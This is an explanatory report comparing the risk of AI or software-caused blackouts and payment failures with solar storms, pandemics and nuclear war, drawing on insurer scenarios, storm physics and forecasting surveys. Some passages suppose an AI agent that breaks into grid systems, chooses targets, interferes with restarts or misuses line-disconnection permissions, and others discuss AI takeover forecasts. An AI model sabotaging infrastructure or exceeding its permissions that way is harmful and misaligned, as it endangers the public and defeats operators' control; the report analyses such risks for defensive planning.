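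Food supply gives a better test. Feeding 340 million people 2,100 calories a day from corn alone would take about 72 million tonnes a year. American farmers harvest around 400 million tonnes, most of which becomes animal feed, fuel or exports. Even just before a harvest, when stocks are lowest, the corn in storage could feed the country for about six months. Moving it would take about 8,000 truckloads a day, which the country's truck fleet could easily handle if it had diesel. But refineries and fuel pumps need electricity, and people would also need clean water and a way to cook.

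Later harvests would be smaller. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that if the whole world lost its industrial infrastructure, average yields of four major crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year and by 35% to 48% once stocks of fertilizer, pesticides and fuel had run out. The worst-hit regions, including parts of North America, would lose up to 75%. A quarter of the usual American corn harvest would still be about 100 million tonnes, more than the 72 million needed, but people would have to plant and harvest it with little machinery. David Denkenberger and others concluded in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016) that the world could avoid mass starvation by planting more land, wasting less food and feeding less grain to animals.

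This research shows that there could be enough food, but not that it would reach people in time. If the whole country had no power for a year, tens of millions of deaths would be plausible, and most would depend on how well people distributed water, food and fuel in the first weeks. Nobody at the hearing presented a model of that. The scenario is also a poor match for a software fault. Graham agreed with Bartlett that an EMP could disable cars and destroy large transformers. A software fault would leave trucks running, and there is no evidence that software could destroy equipment across a whole country.

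### Lloyd's prices a blackout

Insurers have studied a smaller disaster in more detail. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's with the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack that destroys or damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, D.C., and leaves 93 million people without power. In the extreme version, the attackers damage 100 generators.

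| Version | Time until 90% have power | Equivalent in days of total blackout | Loss over five years | Loss per day of total blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2 weeks | 3.8 | $243 billion | $64 billion |
| Longer | 3 weeks | 8.1 | $544 billion | $67 billion |
| Extreme | 4 weeks | 13.8 | $1,024 billion | $74 billion |

The third column shows the total time that different areas spend without power. Even in the four-week version, the average person loses power for only two weeks. At New York's rate, the shorter version would cause about 4,000 deaths and the extreme one about 14,500.

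These losses are based on the simple assumptions that, while the power is out, exports from the region stop completely and consumption and labor productivity fall by half. Lloyd's emphasizes that indirect losses grow faster than the length of the blackout, as businesses move away and investors lose confidence. In its own results, however, the loss per day is only about 15% higher in the longest version of the blackout than in the shortest.

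Lloyd's called the scenario improbable and "not a prediction", but placed it within the 1-in-200 range that insurers must be able to withstand. The statistics on past blackouts in *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (Lloyd's, 2015) are a weak basis for any such probability. They include a July 2012 thunderstorm that supposedly removed 330,000 megawatts from one grid region. According to the same appendix, that region and its neighbor together needed only 194,000 megawatts at their 2014 summer peak. The 93 million figure is also a simplification, because it is the entire population of the two regions.

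### A $3.5 trillion attack on payments

Lloyd's (2023) modeled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated a worldwide loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The losses come from businesses that cannot pay or get paid, from their suppliers and customers, and from weaker consumer confidence.

The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions, weighted by their probabilities. The mildest costs $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion. Lloyd's gives the three versions probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%, which add up to 3.94%. Multiplying that total by $3.5 trillion gives an expected loss of about $140 billion.

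However, the time period is unclear. Lloyd's describes these as probabilities over five years, but also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which implies a chance of about 3.3% *each year*. If the probabilities are annual, the chance of an attack within five years is about 18%, and the expected loss over those years is closer to $700 billion.

Neither figure has much evidence behind it. Lloyd's acknowledged that such attacks "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. Lloyd's figure, like the blackout study's, comes from a scenario, not a forecast. The scenario helps insurers work out whether they could pay the claims, but it gives little indication of how likely those claims are.

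People can also replace a payments system more easily than a model assumes. In 1970, a dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months. People kept writing checks that nobody could cash, shops and pubs accepted them from customers they knew, and the economy kept going. This would be harder today in a city where few shopkeepers know their customers, but it suggests that trade can continue without working banks if people trust each other to pay later.

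### Do financial crises kill people?

A long failure of payments would probably cause a recession, and economists disagree about whether recessions raise or lower the number of deaths. Christopher Ruhm compared American states in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000) and found that when unemployment rose by one percentage point, total deaths fell by about 0.5%, even though suicides rose. In *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (2024), Amy Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that the recession after the 2008 financial crisis lowered the annual American death rate by 2.3%, or more than 50,000 deaths a year, partly because less economic activity meant cleaner air.

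Other researchers have found large death tolls. Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler (2014) linked the same recession to at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America. Mahiben Maruthappu and colleagues (2016) associated it with about 260,000 additional cancer deaths in richer countries, and found that universal health coverage seemed to protect people.

Some of these findings are compatible, because a recession can increase suicides while reducing deaths from pollution and traffic. The cancer estimate is harder to reconcile with the fall in total deaths. It depends on the assumption that earlier trends would have continued without the crisis, whereas Finkelstein and colleagues compared places that the recession hit hard with places it mostly spared. Their method seems more convincing, but their study covers only the United States.

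The evidence of harm is clearer in poor countries. Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady (2013) estimated that the crisis led to between 28,000 and 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. Families there have smaller savings, so a fall in income can mean less food. A financial crisis that began with faulty software in New York or London could therefore cause most of its deaths thousands of miles away.

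None of these studies covers a sudden halt in payments that leaves people unable to buy food or medicine, so the number of deaths in a recession may be a poor guide to the number in the first week of such a halt.

### How severe is each outcome?

The table uses only size to place these outcomes on the ladder of severity from the first section. The laws on which the lowest level is based also set other conditions.

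| Outcome | Estimated size | Level |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | About 90 deaths | Legal catastrophe |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 deaths | Legal catastrophe |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 to 814 deaths | Legal catastrophe |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | About 3,000 deaths | National disaster |
| Lloyd's blackout scenario | $243 billion to $1 trillion, and perhaps 4,000 to 14,500 deaths | National disaster |
| Lloyd's payments scenario | $3.5 trillion worldwide, deaths unknown | National disaster in several countries |
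| Total blackout of 90 million people for a month | 10,000 to a few hundred thousand deaths | National disaster |
| The whole United States without power for a year | Tens of millions of deaths, or about 300 million if the 90% claim were right | National disaster, far above the threshold |

Spain's blackout caused seven confirmed deaths, well below the legal threshold of 50, but the estimated toll of 167 is well above it. The first statistical estimate appeared more than two months after the blackout, so a company with 15 days to report an incident would know only the lower number.

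Even if the 90% claim is right, 300 million deaths would be less than 4% of humanity, below the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. To kill 10%, a blackout would have to spread to many countries and last for months, or lead to something worse, such as a war.

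## How does the danger compare with a solar storm?

A *solar storm* is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that follows an eruption on the Sun. It could black out several countries on the same day, which makes it a useful comparison for the danger from software. Both hazards affect the same lines, transformers and relays, and scientists have far more data on solar storms.

### From the Sun to a transformer

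The Sun sometimes throws off a huge cloud of charged particles and magnetic field. The cloud takes between 14 and 96 hours to reach the Earth, according to NERC's *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report*. When it arrives, it drives currents of millions of amperes through the upper atmosphere. Changes in those currents change the magnetic field below them, which creates a voltage along the ground. This voltage can drive current through a long power line that is grounded at each end.

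If the ground voltage is *E* volts per kilometer, a line of length *L* carries an extra current of roughly

*I* = *EL* / (*R* + *rL*),

where *R* is the resistance of the transformers and ground connections at its ends, and *r* is the line's own resistance per kilometer. Suppose *E* is 2 volts per kilometer, *L* is 300 kilometers, *R* is 3 ohms and *r* is 0.01 ohms per kilometer. The extra current is then 100 amperes. Doubling the line's length would raise it to 133 amperes, and doubling the voltage would raise it to 200.

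Geology also affects the danger from a solar storm. Hydro-Québec's *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm* explains that the province sits on a shield of rock that keeps current from flowing through the ground, so the current flows along the power lines, which are also very long.

A hundred amperes is small compared with what a major line normally carries, but this current flows in one direction for minutes at a time. Transformers need alternating current, which magnetizes their iron cores one way and then the other. The extra current shifts this magnetization in one direction, so for part of each cycle the core cannot be magnetized any further. Stray magnetic fields then heat the transformer's metal parts and can eventually ruin its insulation.

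The overloaded core also distorts the current, which can make relays disconnect healthy equipment. And it absorbs much more reactive power than usual, which lowers the voltage. If the voltage falls too far, the grid collapses even though nothing has broken.

### From telegraphs to power grids

Scientists often grade storms by *Dst*, the average change in the magnetic field near the equator, measured in nanoteslas (nT). The normal field there is about 30,000 nT. A more negative Dst means a stronger storm.

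The usual benchmark is the storm of September 1859, named after Richard Carrington, the English astronomer who saw the flare that preceded it. The cloud of solar plasma reached Earth in under 18 hours. *Solar storm Risk to the north American electric grid* (Lloyd's, 2013) describes how sparks from telegraph lines shocked operators and telegraphs failed across North America and Europe. Estimates of the storm's Dst index, which measures disturbance in Earth's magnetic field, range from about −850 to −1,760 nT. The storm is a benchmark only for strength, because there was no power grid for it to damage.

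The storm of March 13, 1989 reached −589 nT. In Quebec, distorted currents triggered the protection on *static compensators*, devices that hold the voltage steady. Five lines from the James Bay power stations then disconnected. A company statement reproduced by Australia's Bureau of Meteorology puts the loss at 9,450 MW, when customers were using about 21,350 MW. After a loss that size, a grid with *H* = 4 seconds and 25 GVA of generators would drop by nearly 3 Hz in the first second, according to the formula used earlier for falling frequency. Quebec lost power in less than a minute, and six million people were without it for about nine hours.

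Lloyd's gives the cost as C$13.2 billion. That would be about a month of Quebec's economic output at the time, so Lloyd's probably meant C$13.2 million.

Later in the same storm, induced currents ruined a transformer at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey. A storm in 2001 destroyed another in Dunedin, New Zealand. The storms of October 2003 blacked out about 50,000 customers in Sweden for less than an hour, partly because relays were set incorrectly. They also damaged twelve transformers in South Africa, which engineers had thought was too far from the poles to be at risk.

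The solar storm of May 10–12, 2024 was the strongest in two decades, at about −400 nT. Forecasters called North American grid operators six hours before it began, according to NERC (2024). Olson (2026), in *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid*, reports that the grid served all its customers throughout and that companies reported only five equipment events, including one generator outage and the loss of two pieces of voltage equipment.

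During the May 2024 solar storm, New Zealand's power grid had the largest geomagnetically induced currents ever recorded there. Its operators disconnected selected lines under a plan they had practiced, and nobody lost power. The current through one Dunedin transformer peaked at about 113 amperes. Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 “Gannon” G5 Storm*, calculate that it would have reached about 200 amperes without the plan.

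This is good evidence that preparation works against a storm of that size, but weaker evidence that it would work against one like the Carrington event, which was at least twice as strong by the lowest estimate.

### How often does a Carrington-scale storm come?

In 2012, the physicist Pete Riley estimated a 12% chance that a storm at least as strong as −850 nT would strike within ten years. Most later estimates are lower. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) gives two different estimates, depending on the statistical model. *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019) puts the chance at less than 1%. *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* (2015) cites two more estimates, by Kataoka and by Yermolaev and colleagues. The table converts intervals between storms into chances per decade.

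| Estimate | Basis | Chance in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | Power law | 12% |
| Lloyd's, 2013 | Old reports of auroras: once in 100 to 250 years | 4% to 10% |
| Kataoka, 2013 | Statistics of past storms | 4% to 6% |
| Yermolaev and colleagues, 2013 | Measurements from 1976 to 2000: once in 500 years | 2% |
| Riley and Love, 2017 | Power law | 10.3% (0.9% to 18.7%) |
| Riley and Love, 2017 | Lognormal distribution | 3.0% (0.6% to 9.0%) |
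| Moriña and colleagues, 2019 | Weibull distribution | 0.92% (0.46% to 1.87%) |

Much of the difference comes from how quickly storms become rarer with strength in each model. Suppose storms beyond −200 nT come ten times a decade and storms beyond −400 nT come once. Under a *power law*, each doubling of strength divides the frequency by the same factor, here ten, so storms beyond −800 nT come once a century on average. Under an *exponential* law, each additional 200 nT divides the frequency by ten. Going from −400 to −800 nT takes two such steps, so those storms come once every thousand years on average. The same data therefore give a chance of about 10% or about 1% that a storm beyond −800 nT occurs in a given decade, depending on the model.

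Moriña and colleagues found that an exponential tail fitted storms since 1957 better than a power law. But the strongest storm in their data was the 1989 storm, so the fit is weak evidence about storms 50% stronger than that one.

The estimates also depend on the threshold. If a Carrington-scale storm is defined as one that reaches −1,760 nT, Riley's estimate falls to 1.5% and Moriña and colleagues' estimate falls to 0.0005%.

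Older storms are evidence against the lowest estimates. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) estimates the 1872 storm at −834 nT or stronger, and cites another method that gives −1,250 nT. Researchers have estimated a storm in May 1921 at about −900 nT. Under the model of Moriña and colleagues, the chance of two more storms of this size so soon after Carrington's is less than 1%. A simple count of two storms in the 167 years since 1859 gives a chance of about 11% per decade.

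Estimates based on so few storms are uncertain, though. A presentation to the National Academies, which counted only Carrington's storm, put the chance at 6.3%, with a range from below 0.1% to 23%. Riley and Love warned that their figures might be too high if the Sun was entering a quieter period, but Mac Manus and colleagues note that the current solar cycle has been more active than forecast. A chance of a few percent to about 10% a decade seems better supported than one below 1%.

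### Is there a strongest possible storm?

Two estimates of the limit for the Dst geomagnetic index differ by more than a factor of two. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) uses measurements since 1957 to put it at about −851 nT, while *Extreme solar events* (2022) cites a limit of about −2,000 nT.

Physicists also used to think that the Earth's response levels off when the stream of particles from the Sun becomes very strong. Nithin Sivadas and colleagues argued in *Nature* in July 2026 that this leveling is an illusion. Spacecraft measure the stream about 1.5 million kilometers away, and it changes before it arrives, so the highest readings are often overestimates. If a spacecraft measures 20 but only 15 reaches the Earth, the Earth's response to 15 looks like a weak response to 20. Disturbances in a major storm could therefore be twice as strong as scientists had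 estimated, according to YubaNet's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* (2026).

The energy a solar flare can release is limited. *Empirical flare energy limits for the largest historical sunspots* (2026) estimates that the sunspots behind Carrington's flare could, under exceptionally favorable conditions, have released about five times the energy it calculates as typical for sunspots of their size.

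### Hours or months without power?

Experts disagree more about the damage a solar storm would do than about the storm itself. If the voltage collapses but the equipment survives, operators can restart the grid in hours or days, but replacing ruined transformers can take many months.

Lloyd's was more pessimistic in 2013. It estimated that a Carrington-scale storm would leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) estimated worldwide supply chain losses at $0.5 trillion to $2.7 trillion. Lloyd's simulated the heating of each transformer but did not model voltage collapse. It also assumed that costs rise in proportion to the outage's length, which ignores people's ability to adapt.

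The engineer John Kappenman, who has long warned of mass transformer damage, argues that measures such as Dst hide the most dangerous features of a storm. He says some of its sudden bursts can be ten times as strong as experts previously knew. This criticism is fair, because local currents depend on how fast the field changes nearby. Mac Manus and colleagues also cite models of extreme storms in New Zealand in which 13% to 35% of transformers had damaging currents.

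NERC's 2012 task force disagreed. It wrote that its work "does not support" the idea that many transformers would fail, and judged voltage collapse far more likely. It accepted that transformers of certain old designs, or near the end of their lives, could be damaged.

A grid collapse also partly protects transformers from overheating. An induced current overheats a transformer mainly while alternating current is flowing through it, so a collapse in the first minute prevents hours of heating. In 1989, Quebec's grid collapsed early, while the transformer at Salem failed later on a grid that had stayed up. But a sudden collapse can itself cause a voltage surge, and such a surge damaged two transformers in Quebec.

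Newer engineering work gives lower figures. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) estimates that transformer heating in a storm expected once in 250 years would cut off power to about 5.7 million people and cost $2.04 billion a day. If they all went without power for five months, the loss would be about $300 billion, half of Lloyd's lowest figure. An earlier model, cited in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025), gave $6.2 billion to $42 billion a day. The 2024 study's margin of error, about 9%, doesn't cover cascading failures, which its model leaves out.

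The evidence favors a wide blackout lasting hours or days, with perhaps a handful of ruined transformers. But Lloyd's points out that even 10 to 20 failures could cause a long outage if they all served the same densely populated stretch of the Atlantic coast. Widespread transformer loss seems unlikely, though no modern grid has been through a storm as strong as the Carrington Event.

### Two hazards on the same grid

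The grid that covers most of eastern North America has lost a transformer and some smaller equipment to solar storms. Failed alarm software helped cause the 2003 blackout on the same grid, in an area where 50 million people lived. The largest outage a solar storm has caused, in Quebec, affected six million.

| | Carrington-scale solar storm | Autonomous software |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Roughly 1% to 12% a decade | Has contributed to large blackouts, but AI agents have no known case |
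| Warning | Hours or days, but less than an hour for its exact strength | Often none |
| Area | Several countries at once | Wherever the faulty program runs or an agent can get in |
| Likely damage | Voltage collapse and some overheated transformers | Disconnected equipment, wrong settings or false readings |
| During repairs | Another eruption may follow | A bug can recur, and an agent could adapt |
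| Special defenses | Forecasts, planned disconnections, devices that block the current | Separate networks, limited permissions, staged updates |

A solar storm is worse in that it can affect a wider area. Olson notes that induced currents can peak simultaneously across a wide area, so many places lose voltage support at once. In May 2024, induced currents exceeded 90 amperes in five of NERC's six regions. An extreme storm could also push the danger zone toward the southern United States and southern Europe. Neighboring grids usually help a region restart, but after a large storm they may also be without power. Software could cause failures as widely only if many utilities ran the same program. CrowdStrike's update showed how widely one faulty file can spread, but control systems are more varied than office computers.

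A storm does give more warning. Satellites can see an eruption days or hours before the cloud arrives, but they can measure the strength and direction of its magnetic field only 15 to 30 minutes ahead, according to Lloyd's. The strongest storms may leave even less time, because their clouds travel faster. A cloud moving at 2,360 kilometers a second, the average speed of the Carrington storm's cloud, would cover the last 1.5 million kilometers in about 11 minutes. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives, where damage is likely. By comparison, Iberia's grid collapsed within half a minute of the first large disconnection, and nobody had forecast it.

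Software is worse than a solar storm in that it can find weak points. The damage from a storm depends on geology, coastlines and the length of power lines, which engineers can map years in advance. An AI agent that had broken in could choose what to attack and when, then interfere with the restart. Storms can also come in succession. Two great auroras appeared five days apart in 1859, and about six clouds left the Sun in quick succession in May 2024. But a second storm would not target a substation because a crew had just repaired it. An ordinary software fault would not choose targets either, though it could recur each time operators switched the faulty program back on.

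The worst case for a software failure is also much harder to estimate than for a storm. Scientists disagree about the strongest possible storm, but they can calculate the currents it would cause in a given power line. Nobody can calculate the damage an agent would cause, because that depends on which systems it can reach, what permissions it has and which protections it could change. A routine update might alter any of these. A complete blackout is the worst immediate result in both cases, so the uncertainty is mostly about how long it would last.

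We can't get a useful estimate from history of how often AI agents will cause blackouts. If an event hasn't happened in *n* years, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n* a year. Two years without a blackout caused by an AI agent would rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year, and only if the agents and their permissions had stayed the same.

The storm estimates of 1% to 12% a decade equal a chance of about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 80 a year. To be an equal danger to the grid, software would have to cause an equally wide and long blackout that often. Software already has a worse record than solar storms for blackouts that last less than a day or two. But a solar storm seems the more credible cause of a blackout that covers much of a continent for weeks, because nobody has shown that software could hit so many grids at once or ruin so many transformers.

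### Which protections work against both?

Spare transformers are useful whatever destroyed the originals, and neither a solar storm nor a computer network can reach a spare in a warehouse. Moving and installing one can still take weeks or months. Research by the Electric Power Research Institute, which Power Magazine cites, suggests that crews could install temporary transformers within days. These could supply customers while permanent replacements were built.

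Better relay settings would also help with both hazards, because protection that reacted to distorted currents contributed to the blackouts in Quebec and Sweden. Utilities that test their settings against a voltage rise could test them against distorted currents too. Black-start plants, backup telephones and crews who can work switches by hand would speed recovery from either hazard.

Other measures are specific to solar storms. Blocking devices can keep induced current out of a transformer, but they would do nothing against a bug in a control room. Lloyd's estimated in 2013 that protecting the 1,000 most vulnerable American transformers would cost $100 million. With the lowest probability in the earlier table, 0.92% a decade, and Lloyd's lowest loss estimate, $600 billion, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a decade. Even if the loss estimate is ten times too high, the devices would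 pay for themselves within ten years if they prevented a fifth of the damage.

Some defenses against storms could add to the danger from software. New Zealand's plan involves disconnecting 24 lines, and an agent with permission to carry it out could do so on a false alarm. In 2024, trained staff made the disconnections. Storm forecasts usually give people enough time to do this, so a utility would gain little by handing the job to an agent.

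## How do published rankings place it beside pandemics, nuclear war and solar storms?

AI is at or near the top of several published rankings of global dangers, above pandemics and far above solar storms. But those rankings mostly measure the chance of human extinction or of a death toll in the hundreds of millions, which a blackout or a payments failure would be very unlikely to cause. Governments and insurers also measure smaller disasters, but they usually put all blackouts in one category, whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent caused them. A software failure that leaves humans in charge therefore has no clear place in either kind of list.

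### How the measure changes the order

Suppose a regional blackout has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. A pandemic with a 0.1% annual chance of killing 100 million people would average 100,000 deaths a year, a thousand times as many, even though it is only a tenth as likely.

The table adds a payments failure and some other measures. All the inputs are invented.

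| | Blackout | Payments failure | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 500 | 100 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Loss if it happens | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Expected loss a year | $10 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of extinction each year | None | None | 1 in a million |
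| Spending on prevention a year | $5 million | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Expected deaths per $1 million spent | 20 | 5 | 10 |

The payments failure ranks first by likelihood and economic loss, and the pandemic ranks first by deaths and chance of extinction. The blackout ranks first by neglect, measured here as expected deaths per million dollars of current spending on prevention.

The economic loss leaves out the value of the lives lost. If each life counts as $10 million, a little less than American agencies typically use, the pandemic's 100,000 expected deaths add $1 trillion a year and put it far ahead. The measure of neglect shows how little money a problem gets, but not whether more money would help.

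### How many deaths pandemics and nuclear war cause on average

Pandemics have the firmest baseline because they keep happening. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) studied four centuries of epidemics and estimated that a pandemic of similar severity has about a 2% chance in any year. Together, these estimates imply about 300,000 expected deaths a year, not counting worse pandemics. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (Noy and Uher, 2022) cites an estimate that the Black Death, which was much worse, killed 5% to 14% of humanity.

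Nuclear war is much harder to estimate. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but by the rule used earlier for blackouts, 81 years without an event rule out only rates above about 3.7% a year. The death toll is uncertain too. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that soot from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could block enough sunlight to starve more than 2 billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion.

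A month-long blackout that cut all power to 90 million people and killed 100,000 would have to happen three times a year to match the pandemic figure. Blackouts like the one in Texas in 2021, which killed about 700 people, would have to happen more than 400 times a year. These comparisons are rough, but no plausible correction would raise expected deaths from blackouts to the level of pandemics.

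### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

There is little historical evidence about nuclear war and AI, so researchers have asked people to forecast them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on a particular danger, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. They estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They then spent four months trying to persuade one another, with cash rewards for success.

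The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The superforecasters ranked nuclear war first at 4%, then AI at about 2%. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that they gave 1% for natural pandemics and 0.8% for engineered ones. The experts ranked AI first at 12%, followed by nuclear war at 8%, engineered pandemics at 3% and natural pandemics at 0.85%.

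The experts' order is less meaningful than it looks, because the AI figure comes from AI experts and the nuclear figure from nuclear experts. People may choose a field because they already think its subject is dangerous. The superforecasters' order is a better comparison because the same people judged every danger, but they may have been poor judges of AI. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. AI reached that level that month.

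The participants who did best on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term dangers than the rest, so the institute also could not use these results to decide whom to trust about 2100.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views through debate. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

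In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says the groups differed largely about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. He also admits that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their answers were about a million times lower. Experts are probably less swayed by the wording, but the institute had not tested this.

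The newest figures come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates for two futures. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
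|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every other danger. This makes the categories overlap. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, for example, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics.

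None of these forecasts separates a takeover from other harm by AI. But even the worst blackout considered earlier would fall well short of the threshold, so the estimates for AI must reflect almost entirely the risk of takeovers, engineered diseases and wars. They are of very little use for judging the risk of blackouts or bank failures.

### Rankings by extinction

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from several causes: 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and supervolcanoes. These are one person's judgments after years of reading, and Ord warns that the true values could easily be three times higher or lower. His table does not list solar storms. Because it covers only existential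 catastrophes, it also excludes any software failure that people recovered from, however many it killed.

The tournament's superforecasters also estimated the risk of extinction, and commenters on the institute's announcement compared their figures with Ord's. The superforecasters put AI at 0.38%, nuclear war at 0.074% and engineered pandemics at 0.01%, which makes nuclear war about seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. Ord instead considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord and the superforecasters both put AI first, but the superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI when they judged the chance of killing 10% of humanity.

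An older poll shows this effect more clearly. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford estimated how likely various causes were to kill different numbers of people before 2100. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), and the table gives those for five of the causes.

| Cause | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction |
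|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

AI ranks last of the five for killing a million people and joint first for extinction. The median answer was the same for AI killing a billion people as for AI killing everyone, so participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion would probably go on to kill everyone. The poll covered only superintelligent AI, which leaves out the ordinary trading programs and agents that might crash a market or a grid.

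### A study that puts AI above solar flares

The economists Noy and Uher reviewed research on solar flares, supervolcanoes, deadly pandemics and AI that does not share human goals. They concluded that AI most likely poses the highest "global catastrophic and existential risk" of the four. For the probability of an AI catastrophe, they rely mainly on Ord's 10% and the 2008 poll's 5%, along with a paper by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger that also ranks AI first.

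These three sources are not fully independent. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which hosted the 2008 conference where the poll was taken. Noy and Uher write that AI had the highest extinction probability in that poll, but it tied with nanotechnology weapons. Few people today rank nanotechnology weapons near the top, so the participants' agreement may not be strong evidence about AI either.

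The type of evidence also varies by danger. For solar storms, Noy and Uher report dates, frequencies and several estimates of the cost of a long blackout, mostly between $0.5 trillion and $3.4 trillion. They could not find any estimate of specific social or economic effects for AI, so the two dangers can't be compared by economic loss. AI ranks far higher by extinction risk. The only solar event that Noy and Uher connect with extinction is a flare 100,000 times as energetic as the Carrington event, which might happen once in 20 million years. That is a 0.0005% chance per century, compared with Ord's 10% for AI.

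Noy and Uher distinguish general AI from narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, and they mention software viruses that damage critical infrastructure around the world. They cite Turchin and Denkenberger's argument that researchers have neglected such dangers even though these could arrive sooner. But they judge narrow AI less likely than general AI to cause an existential catastrophe, so their ranking is a poor reason to think software threatens the power grid more than a solar storm does.

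### RAND's six threats

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND summarized the evidence on each risk and estimated likelihoods and consequences where it thought this was feasible. It did not combine the results into a single ranking.

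Solar storms are missing from RAND's assessment because Congress chose its six subjects. RAND wrote it for the Department of Homeland Security, which had to carry out Congress's request. The omission is a little odd. The threats covered by the law, as quoted by the think tank AEI, include those that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and a severe solar storm fits that description better than most asteroids do. So the absence of solar storms from the list is no evidence that experts consider them a minor danger.

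RAND's chapter on AI comes closest to separating takeover from other harm. It covers how AI might contribute to nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, and then, under separate headings, the disruption of social, economic and critical infrastructure systems and the disempowerment of humanity. But it gives no probability for either of these last two, so a reader cannot tell which RAND considers the larger danger. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a summary in RAND's newsletter, reports that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been growing.

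### Britain's risk register

Since July 2026, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) has been the most direct comparison of these hazards, although only for Britain. It covers 87 risks, some with more than one scenario. For each scenario, officials describe the worst version they consider plausible, then grade its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Experts outside the government review the results.

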